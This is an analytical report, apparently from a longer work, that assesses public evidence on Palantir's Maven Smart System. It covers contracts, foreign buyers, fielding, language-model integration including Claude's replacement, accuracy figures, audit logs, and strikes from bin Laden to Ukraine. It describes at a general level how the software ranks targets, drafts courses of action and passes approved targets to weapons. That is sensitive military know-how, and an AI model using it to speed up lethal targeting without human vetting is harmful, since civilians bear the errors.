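Feinberg's memo also moved every MSS contract onto the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Army signed this agreement in the summer of 2025. Altair's *10 mld USD dla Palantir od US Army* (2025) reported that it allows purchases of up to $10 billion over ten years and replaced 75 separate contracts. The $10 billion is also a ceiling, and most of what it covers need not involve targeting.

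The agreement removed the fees charged by resellers, firms that supply other companies' software under their own government contracts. The public record of such a sale may name the reseller and not Palantir, so a search for "Palantir" can miss it. Direct purchases are easier to find, but their purpose may become harder to identify, because orders for targeting licences and personnel software can now fall under the same agreement.

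Much of Palantir's military work is administrative or logistical. Army Vantage, which the Army extended in December 2024 for $400.7 million with a ceiling of $618.9 million, handles troop readiness, logistics, recruiting and finance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024). In September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir a $48.1 million contract for a system to track ammunition from production to use, which will replace nine older platforms, according to Terrill's *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026). The same month, the Army placed $192 million in production orders for TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node), a mobile ground station. Palantir leads that work and Anduril handles the hardware, according to Smith's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (2026). Adding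 these three sums together would overstate Palantir's targeting business, because the first two contracts cover administration and logistics.

The product name is not a reliable guide to how the software is used either. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that MSS now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so a new MSS licence may go to an officer who plans fuel deliveries.

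The public database of federal contracts leaves out classified ones, and the budget of the NGA, which paid for much of Maven's computer vision, is also classified. The Pentagon's unclassified orders appear in the database only after about 90 days. The absence of a contract is therefore poor evidence that an agency is not a customer, and any public total is a minimum. The public record on the CIA, an early customer, consists largely of leaks and the history of In-Q-Tel's investment.

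### Customers abroad

Foreign governments publish less than the United States, and several of the best-known deals were announced without a price. NATO bought its version, MSS NATO, in the spring of 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations, and did not announce what it paid. The purchase took six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to Hi-Tech.ua's *Palantir artificial intelligence system adopted for NATO use*, which relayed a Financial Times report. A NATO licence does not mean that each member's own forces have the software.

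Poland signed its own contract on 27 November 2026, for five years and about $300 million. Jones (2026), in *Poland signs AI deal with ‘controversial’ US tech firm Palantir*, reports that MSS will run there under the name Saturn, so later accounts of Polish operations may not mention Maven or Palantir. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, an article on an anti-war news site, quotes the defence ministry's terms, under which the software will run on the military's closed network and Palantir will have no access to the data, the encryption keys or the system from outside. If a Polish strike went wrong, the ministry would therefore hold the evidence of what the software displayed. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that all the commands and branches of the armed forces would benefit, from the General Staff to the Territorial Defence Forces. His statement,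 made on the day of signing, described a plan and does not show that any of them had the software.

In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a three-year, £75 million enterprise agreement with Palantir. In September 2025 it announced a partnership that could bring the company up to £750 million of work over five years, with targeting among the stated purposes. That December it gave Palantir a contract of about £240 million without a competition. The £750 million is potential work and probably includes some of the £240 million contract, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

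The Israeli defence ministry and Palantir agreed a "strategic partnership" in January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza. A Palantir executive told Bloomberg that the technology would support "war-related missions". This describes the purpose more openly than any of the American notices, but it doesn't specify a price, product or military unit. Polskie Radio reports that Palantir denies any link to Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems that Israeli forces have used for targeting. The partnership does not contradict the denial, because the ministry could buy Palantir's software for one purpose and use other systems for another.

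Ukraine's digital ministry reached an agreement with Palantir in 2023, and its economy ministry reached one on demining in 2024. The evidence that Ukrainian forces use the software to choose targets comes from interviews and reporting, and the demining agreement does not add to it. For Sweden, the evidence is press reports of a purchase, which are weaker than a contract notice or an agreement signed by a minister.

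### What Palantir tells its investors

Palantir's annual reports add very little to this list because they mostly give totals. The company's revenue in 2024 was $2.87 billion, about 55 percent of it from governments, a category that includes health services and tax authorities as well as armies. Palantir counts each agency that signs and pays separately as one customer, so a growing number of government customers may mean new governments or more agencies within a government that was already buying.

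Palantir's financial reports also include a figure similar to a contract ceiling. At the end of 2024, the company put its "remaining deal value" at about $5.4 billion, which assumes that customers take up every option and nobody cancels. Many of its contracts allow the customer to cancel without giving a reason. Accounting rules also require Palantir to report the amount that customers were firmly bound to pay, which was about $1.7 billion. Both figures have published definitions, but journalists describing the scale of the company's commitments are likely to prefer the larger one.

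Company filings are stronger evidence when they admit something against the company's interest, since misleading investors is illegal. If Palantir's annual report said its software had failed in an operation, that would be strong evidence. A report that mentions no failure is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a single failed strike would rarely affect the accounts enough to require disclosure.

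### From licence to fielding

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), an administrative message sent to the software's intended users in September 2025, gives considerably more detail than a contract notice. The purchase began with an urgent request from a field headquarters, the I Marine Expeditionary Force, for an AI-enabled battle management system. In August 2025 the Marine Corps bought unlimited access to the Maven Smart System (MSS) on the military's secret-level network for a long list of units, including the 1st Marine Division, the 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit and Task Force 51/5th Marine Expeditionary Brigade, which has its headquarters in Bahrain.

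This official record is far better evidence than a spending figure. It comes from the user, names units, and mentions components such as Target Workbench alongside others for logistics and data management. More than five months before the war on Iran, it listed CENTCOM, which would run the war, among the combatant commands adopting MSS. That comes close to establishing claim 2, that the units in the operation had the software, at least for the headquarters.

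The evidence is less conclusive for the Marine units on the list. The message gave everyone in those units with access to the secret network the right to an account, but a marine still had to register with the NGA, request access and wait for somebody to review the request by hand. The list also includes the Marine Corps' budget office, schools and bases, which received the licence on the same terms as the infantry. In October 2026 the Corps told its commands to give all authorised personnel an account on every network they may use (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). That instruction would hardly have been needed if everyone covered by the licence already had an account.

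The number of MSS users across the US military grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defence for research and engineering (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). MSS is therefore in wide use, but the figures do not distinguish a planner at CENTCOM from a National Guard officer on a course.

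Contracts, budgets and filings establish claim 1, that the customer holds a licence, for the United States, Britain, Poland and NATO. They establish it less precisely for Israel and Ukraine, where the terms are not public. They sometimes also establish claim 2. Two other kinds of document would provide more evidence. A statement of work, the part of an order that sets out the tasks, would show whether the buyer wanted MSS for targeting or for supply, where the work took place, and whether Palantir staff were to work alongside the users. A record of fielding would show when a unit received its accounts, which version and components it had, and how many of its people had finished training.

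For CENTCOM, these documents would show whether the cell that prepared the first strikes on Iran had the targeting tools and training in how to use them. When DefenseScoop asked CENTCOM in the spring of 2026 whether the change in the programme's status might disrupt its use of MSS, the command referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

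## Product documents, demonstrations and exercises

Fielding records would show whether an officer had MSS, but it is easier to find out what the officer could do with it, because Palantir and the Pentagon are keen to publicise the software. They have released demonstration videos and given conference talks, the Army has let researchers watch a development exercise, and CSIS has read unpublished Palantir documentation. Nearly all of this material comes from people who sell the software, bought it or helped to develop it. It is good evidence of which functions MSS has, since users would soon notice if one were missing, but weaker evidence of how well those functions work.

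### One target on the screen

Cameron Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that giving soldiers AI that could find objects in video did not work by itself, the news site Pirate Wires reported. The models could find cars and people, but staffs made decisions using whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email, and detections did not fit into that process. The programme then focused on the workflow, which is most of what MSS now provides.

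In a hypothetical example of that workflow, a drone films a missile launcher on a truck, and the video enters MSS as one of many feeds. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and people in the industry say the number has grown considerably since. Staff may also want ground radar, intercepted signals, documents, and synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images through cloud and at night. Before MSS, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places.

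A computer-vision model labels a truck as a launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst accepts or rejects the label. If the analyst accepts it, staff can manage the launcher as a target in the Target Workbench, which sorts targets by priority, and send the strike request up the chain of command from the same system.

The software also proposes ways to hit the launcher. It ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and according to Klare's account of Stanley's presentation, it can draft a course of action that includes the direction of attack and the munition. All of this is based on the truck having been identified as a launcher, and even a perfect match of weapon to target is not evidence that the identification was correct.

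According to the online encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, once a person has approved a strike, the target data can go straight into the Army's artillery fire-control system or over a data link as a track for other forces to act on. In an exercise in early 2023, Maven passed a target through an air operations centre, and a B-52 bomber dropped live ordnance on a training target. After a strike, staff can store the damage assessment in the same system. According to Klare, the software can then go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

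The Pentagon's public demonstrations follow roughly this route, starting with an object that a model has just detected, which suits a dynamic target. A building that has been on file for ten years enters later, as an existing record, and the demonstrations do not show whether the screen would show a reviewer how old the record is or when anyone last checked it. The demonstrations are also more orderly than a real staff's work. According to Harper, Stanley said in September 2026 that units take the process they receive and "reconstruct it" to improve it, so two headquarters with the same software may work through different steps.

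### The six capabilities and the language models

In the documentation that CSIS reviewed, Palantir gives a non-exhaustive list of six baseline capabilities for MSS. Battlespace management is the shared live map, target management covers the target records, and computer-vision detections are the boxes around detected objects. The fourth, "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution", seems from its name to matter most for fixed sites chosen in advance, but CSIS gives no further details of it.

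Machine-assisted disclosure, a function in Maven, helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It tracks the rules, processes requests and sends out what staff may release, and it includes a policy library that runs on a language model. Officers can therefore use AI in Maven without choosing targets.

The sixth capability is generative AI, which MSS gets through Palantir's AIP. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and have a language model analyse them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and test their own functions that use a language model, without writing code. A function that an officer built this way would probably not appear in any Palantir manual. If the function left a warning out of a summary, an investigator would have to divide the fault among the officer,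 Palantir and the company that made the model.

In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions, receiving several proposed courses of action and moving one forward. The functions shown were still planned when Palantir published the video. By March 2026, Palantir was describing an assistant that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA until 2025, said that language models could also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Klare reports that with Claude added, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

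Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejected the idea that AI picks the targets. "That's not what's happening," he told CBS in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). His statement is compatible with Klare's account if "picking" means approving. But even when people make every decision, the software can influence which buildings a commander considers by ranking the list (claim 5).

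The best-known figure for what language models add comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. She told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before them and 5,000 with them. An unnamed NGA official quoted in the book also described a fivefold gain, so the two figures may come from the same source. It isn't clear what counts as processing a target. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks of war, a tenth or less of the supposed capacity. Either the staffs used only a small part of that capacity, or most of the targets they processed were far from being struck.

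### What the software can automate

Palantir representatives said in May 2026 that the platform behind MSS could connect the whole sequence from sensor to weapon once an operator had approved the target, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval and passed on the targeting data by phone or tablet.

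One representative described an automated strike in which the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then had only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. A second person still had to approve the target, and that person can ask what it is and what the evidence is. A pilot who receives coordinates in the fire-control computer may be unable to check independently what is there, especially if the target is a building over the horizon.

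Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that a human stays in the loop and that the system adapts "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. On this account, the customer decides how much of the work people do. Whether an analyst had to open the imagery before approving a target, or could approve twenty at once, would depend on the particular headquarters and its settings, and the product documents do not show which was the case. Company representatives also told Janes that some European armed forces, which they did not name, were further along than others in linking sensors to weapons automatically.

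The Janes interviews are good evidence that the connection works technically, because a false claim would embarrass Palantir in front of its customers, but they do not show that American forces used it this way in any war.

### Claude's entry and replacement

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and for more than a year after its partnership with Palantir began, MSS had no language model from any other company. In July 2025, Anthropic received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions arose when they renegotiated that contract and the Pentagon asked for wording that would allow "any lawful use".

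On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Agencies had six months to comply, so Claude was still in use when the war on Iran began the next day. On 17 March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Claude was therefore almost certainly available to some of the staffs that planned the opening strikes. This establishes only claim 2, and only for the language model.

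Even in March, the armed forces did not all have the same tools. Three days after Stanley spoke, a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in MSS because of the Pentagon's guidance (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

Replacing it was slow because, according to Scientific American, engineers had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, blamed the difficulty on the Pentagon's reliance on a single supplier. He said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that the MSS and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

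The wider Pentagon took longer to stop using Anthropic's tools. The BBC reported on 5 October that it had done so, and Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the story in Spanish. A Korean summary of the report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), adds that the department had aimed for the end of August but missed that date because Claude was in so many systems. If Michael is right, Claude was not in MSS for the whole summer, though "months ago" leaves the date of the switch uncertain by many weeks.

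Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application builders choose among them. Until early 2026, an investigator could tell from the date of a strike which language model a staff could have used in MSS. Now the investigator would also need to know which application the staff was using and which model its builder had chosen.

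Sankar added that the change had no operational impact. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He offered no measurements, and he had managed the replacement and was defending it during a lawsuit. Models make different kinds of mistakes, so staff who had learned Claude's typical errors had to learn those of its successor, in some cases during a war.

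A judge in California found in August that one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was retaliation for the company's speech about AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In June, a presidential memo had required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that forces depend on.

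### Scarlet Dragon

The most impressive figure for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used to develop the software. *Building the Tech Coalition*, by the Georgetown researcher Probasco (2024), reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using MSS had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

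The exercises started with simple simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers rehearsed finding and locating possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, prioritizing the rest, assigning them to firing units and striking them. Developers worked beside the soldiers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, and the program sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose version worked best. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. This design is well suited to finding out what soldiers need from software.

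Probasco's team interviewed people at the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise, and received data from the corps, which was a partner in the research. The study was about how the Army managed to develop the software, and Probasco deliberately left out operational detail. The published comparison therefore does not include how many targets either cell handled, over what period, or how many it got wrong. A separate company, MORSE, tested the software continuously, but the study contains none of its results.

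The score measured speed and manpower. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later CENTCOM, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting. The study does not report whether the 20 people made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000. It also compares an exercise with the 2003 war, in which the enemy was trying to hide and targeting errors killed people. By 2023 the Army had better satellites, networks and drones, so some of the saving may have come without MSS.

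Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike one. A cell of 20 people working at that rate would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That is plenty of time to assess a tank in an open field but very little to assess a building whose use may have changed.

Sankar's figures for planning are more extreme. He told CBS that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the work per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine a target folder in that time, so if the figure is accurate, either the planner receives targets that other people have already vetted, or staff now do less vetting. The first is more likely, because Sankar was describing the planning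 of strikes. If so, his comparison leaves out vetting, the stage at which staff would discover, for example, that a barracks had become a clinic.

### How accurate the detections are

Accuracy figures exist only for computer vision, and they are old. Critics still quote the 2024 Pentagon data cited by Livingstone, in which Maven made correct identifications about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The staffing comparison did not measure correctness.

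The 60 and 84 figures compare a model working alone with people working alone. In MSS a person reviews the model's boxes, so it matters how often the two together are right and whether the person would be right less often without the boxes, but neither figure measures this.

It is also unclear what kinds of mistakes make up the other 40 percent. A detector can miss a launcher, which endangers the side using the detector, or mistake a bus for a launcher, which endangers the passengers. In a hypothetical example, a model scans a region with 10 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, finds 60 percent of the launchers, and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It makes 6 correct detections and 100 false ones. Only about 6 percent of its detections are correct, but it classifies nearly 99 percent of all vehicles correctly. A press release could give the 60, 6 or 99 percent figure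 as the model's accuracy.

Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after it went into use over the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The later figure of 60 percent is for the much harder task of telling one military vehicle from another, so it does not mean that the models got worse.

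Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) that identifying objects for strikes is harder than identifying them to follow an army's movements. Analysts following an army may only need to know that an object is a tank, but for a strike it can matter legally and politically whether the tank is a T-72 or the newer T-90. The training images therefore need very detailed labels and must include examples of what the object is not. Someone must also keep updating them, because the enemy repaints, modifies and disguises its equipment. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need. Pierson wants the intelligence agencies to use computer vision far more, so this account of its difficulties carries some weight.

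Newer public figures cover the volume of imagery and the number of systems replaced, not accuracy. The NGA's director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said that computer vision had helped analysts go through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, but the analysis of that extra imagery could contain any number of errors. Stanley's claim that MSS replaced eight or nine systems had become "six, eight, ten" by September 2026, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). CSIS wrote in 2026 that MSS had by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises, and that it speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gave no error rates for either claim. The models have very probably improved since 2024, but there is no public information on how much,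 or in what weather. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how Maven had performed in the war on Iran.

Probasco reports that operators in Scarlet Dragon switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop, and calls their scepticism justified. They could do this because the mistakes were visible in the imagery. Better detection would not have helped them with a building whose file was out of date, because a model can correctly label a building without helping anyone find out that it is now a school.

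### What the logs could settle

Documents, demonstrations and exercises show what MSS can do with a target, but an investigator would need the records the software kept at the time to find out what it did with a particular one. Public descriptions of MSS contain little about these records. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities does not include an audit log, although a marketing list might well omit such a routine feature.

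Detailed records probably exist. MSS carries a request for a strike from the analyst to the commander and on to the firing unit, so it almost certainly stores the request and the approval. It also stores damage assessments, and it must identify each user because it limits what they can see by role and clearance. The 18th Airborne Corps gave Probasco's team data from the system, so the Army can extract at least some of what MSS records.

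Supporting claim 4, that the software handled a given target, would require only an entry with the target's identifying number and a time. Supporting claim 5, that its output shaped the decision, would require the order of events. If the building was already on an approved list before anyone opened it in MSS, the software probably did not put it there. If it first appeared in a list that a language model generated that morning, and an officer approved the list unchanged, the software's influence would be hard to deny. An investigator would want to know which model and version produced the list, what the user asked for, which warnings were on the screen and whether anyone opened the imagery. The suppliers of the vision and language models, rather than Palantir, may hold some of this information.

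Commands would also need rules on which records to keep and how to read them. Pierson writes that there is little doctrine on confidence scores, uncertainty or auditability when people work with these models. An analyst's decision to accept a detection that the model rated at 55 percent is different from a decision to accept one rated at 98 percent, but the two would look the same in a log that records only "validated".

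Even a complete log has to be interpreted. If an officer had a target folder open for four seconds before approving it, the officer may have been negligent, or may have spent an hour reviewing a paper copy the day before. An investigator would have to ask the officer to find out which.

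## Official statements, press reports and books on particular operations

While the logs stay secret, the public learns about Palantir's part in particular operations from commanders at briefings, executives on television, former officials talking to reporters, and writers who collect their accounts. Some of these people know a great deal, but nearly all have a reason to favor one version of events. The story that Palantir's software helped find Osama bin Laden has done the most for the company's reputation, but very little evidence supports it.

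### The hunt for bin Laden

American special forces killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Pakistan in May 2011. Many writers have since credited Palantir's software with helping the CIA to find him. Sulkin (2025), in *Palantir Has Lots of Enemies. Do They Even Know What It Does?*, treats the matter as settled and describes a company that can "kill Osama bin Laden". Gibson (2026), in *Horseman of the Apocalypse*, lists the killing among the uses of Palantir's software.

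Climateer Investing's *Is Palantir's Crystal Ball Just Smoke and Mirrors?* (2020) reposts a New York magazine article whose reporter looked for the origin of the claim that Palantir helped find Osama bin Laden and found only one, Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*. Bowden does not say that anyone used Palantir in the raid. He writes that the hunt "for bin Laden and others" drew on an enormous database, that searching it took better software than the government could write, and that Palantir, "for instance", had produced a program that did the job elegantly. A reader can easily take this to mean that the CIA found bin Laden with Palantir. A Wall Street Journal (2013) columnist did so, quoting the passage, calling it "tellingly brief", and asserting that Palantir's technology "is known to have been key in locating bin Laden". Palantir put the column on its website. In a Forbes profile the same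 year, Greenberg and Mac quoted Bowden's remark that the software deserved the name "Killer App". Dozens of articles repeated the claim, but if the magazine is right about its origin, they all rest on one source.

Bowden's account of the hunt is less specific. In a 2012 interview with Connecticut Public, he credited computers and the speed of modern intelligence work in general. The decisive step in his account was the CIA's tracking of a man who seemed to be bin Laden's courier. Officials gave the same explanation after the raid, in a briefing that Small Wars Journal published, and traced the trail to detainees who had pointed to people in bin Laden's inner circle. A leaked Guantánamo memo in the collection of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes how the CIA followed the courier lead. Linking a courier's alias to a telephone and a car is the kind of work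 Palantir's software does. Its use would therefore be consistent with the official account, but that account gives no reason to think it was used.

The New York reporter interviewed more than a dozen former military and intelligence officials and found nobody in national security or intelligence who believed that Palantir had played a significant role in the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Some of them had helped persuade agencies to work with the company, so not all were hostile to it. John Poindexter, who ran the Pentagon data-mining programme to which Bowden compared Palantir's, may have had a grudge, because Palantir's founders had rejected his advice to team up with one of the programme's contractors. Few people knew about the hunt while it was going on, so some of those interviewed may have been in no position to know which software the analysts used.

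Palantir has neither confirmed nor denied the story. When Lev-Ram (2016) asked chief executive Alex Karp about it for *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data*, he replied, "I can't comment on our specific national security successes." He added that the company was proud of its work, which involved "finding terrorists and sometimes taking them out". In a New York magazine article written days before Palantir listed its shares, a Silicon Valley veteran said the company was wrapping itself in "the mystique of being used to kill people". Karp's refusal to comment is therefore weak evidence for the story, because Palantir had little to gain from denying it even if it was false.

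The CIA's reaction does not settle the matter either. *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think* (Alden, 2017) cites three people with direct knowledge who described tension between the company and the agency, partly because Palantir had failed to stop publicity about its supposed role. The CIA might have resented the story because it was true and secret, or because it was false and gave a contractor credit that belonged to the agency's analysts. The sources also said the software had become ingrained at the CIA. This makes it plausible that the bin Laden team had it in 2011 (claim 2), but the public evidence firmly supports only claim 1.

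### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, they also fired on a van a few hundred metres away. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer they were driving home from an olive press, lost his right hand and later part of the arm.

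Nobody outside the military connected the van with AI for more than six years, until the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published *Project Maven* (2026). According to *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), the book revealed that Maven's computer vision had detected a vehicle at Barisha that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound at the time.

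*Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the minutes around the strike using the Pentagon's own file, which NPR obtained by suing. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres along the road. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van and then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver had two or three seconds to react. The Pentagon concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by not stopping.

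NPR's account of the file does not mention AI, but this does not count against Manson's story, because the reviewers were assessing whether the dead and injured were civilians. Airwars has read hundreds of such reviews and found none that examined the technology used to choose a target. *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, in Just Security, reports that in this 14-page review, the reviewers discounted photographs of the burnt-out van because they had no metadata showing when and where they were taken. Social media companies remove this metadata automatically. The military had not asked for it in any of the 93 earlier requests for information, from 2016 and 2017, that Airwars checked.

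Manson must have relied on people with access to the operation or the programme, who had a motive to tell this story. In the official version, the van carried fighters, so a model that spotted it while everyone else was looking at the compound had protected American soldiers. Airwars repeats the same detail as an accusation because it believes Barakat. The story was flattering to the programme when it began, which is a reason for some caution. But it is specific enough that a witness could contradict it, and I know of no official denial.

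If the account is right, it supports claim 4, that the system handled this target, and probably claim 5, because the detection brought the van to the commander's attention. Claim 6 is much less certain. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have reached the soldiers on the road in about 50 seconds, and they would very likely have noticed it, so the model may have gained them only part of a minute. The model was correct that the object was a vehicle, but people decided that it was hostile, based on a few seconds' warning. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" overstates what this evidence shows.

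The evidence about Palantir's own role is weaker still. Kraus (2026) explains in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that early users usually fed Maven's detections into whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Palantir was then one of several organisations building a dedicated display, and other companies made the models. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that Maven was used against al-Baghdadi and in the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. It gives no details about either operation, so the evidence on Soleimani goes no further than claim 3, and it concerns Maven rather than Palantir. These reviews and Shabibi's article all draw on Manson, so they do not corroborate her account.

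The Pentagon has disputed that the men were civilians. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the Pentagon had opened a second investigation after NPR's work, and Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, tried to connect Schuyler Moore's statement about the strikes of 2 February 2024 to one death. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres from a parked car in Iraq when an American strike hit the car. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes that night had killed one civilian, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. His family received a condolence letter, dated 29 January 2025 and signed by the Air Force chief of staff, that did not explain what had happened.

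Airwars asked the military whether AI caused the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

The second answer makes the first much weaker evidence. "No indication" is informative only if the investigators looked for AI and had records that would have shown its use. A command that cannot match a strike to its own announced list of targets probably had no such records available. But it is hard to believe that CENTCOM could count its targets without having a list of them, so perhaps the spokesperson meant only that the press office could not find out.

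As her command's chief technology officer, Moore was well placed to know which tools it used, but she also had a reason to promote them. She spoke in the month of the strikes, when they looked like a success, and well before the Pentagon admitted a civilian death. The command became much less sure about the AI once it had a death to explain. Airwars also goes further than Moore's quoted words. It writes that the targets "had been identified with support from" Maven, while Moore said that the military used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

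The evidence on al-Rawi's death supports claim 3, that someone used AI in the operation that killed him. Airwars adds that the 18th Airborne, which had helped develop MSS, was behind the strikes, and this makes it more likely that the software was used in this case. Nobody outside the military can establish more without the list of targets, and the Airwars investigation's own headline is phrased as a question.

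### Ukraine

Palantir's software has supported Ukrainian gunners in two ways. American staff used MSS to look for Russian equipment and passed what they found to Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces have used Palantir's software themselves. Karp did not distinguish between the two in his best-known boast.

The American route is the better documented. Soon after the invasion in February 2022, the US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps. Its vision models were poor at first because nobody had trained them on snow or Russian tanks. On the Carnegie Endowment's podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*), Manson said the team called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", packages that often gave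 a possible target's elevation, approximate location and the time of the sighting. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In one case, Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Americans reported what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

That launcher is among the strongest cases in the public record. The American report came first, the strike followed within minutes, and Manson's sources said that the Americans were much better than the Ukrainians at finding such launchers. This supports claim 5 and makes claim 6 reasonable. Yet the account comes from the American side, including the judgement that the object was a launcher, and the result also depended on the satellites, other companies' models and the people who checked the detections. Checking was a large job because, according to *Point, click, destroy*,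 Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine.

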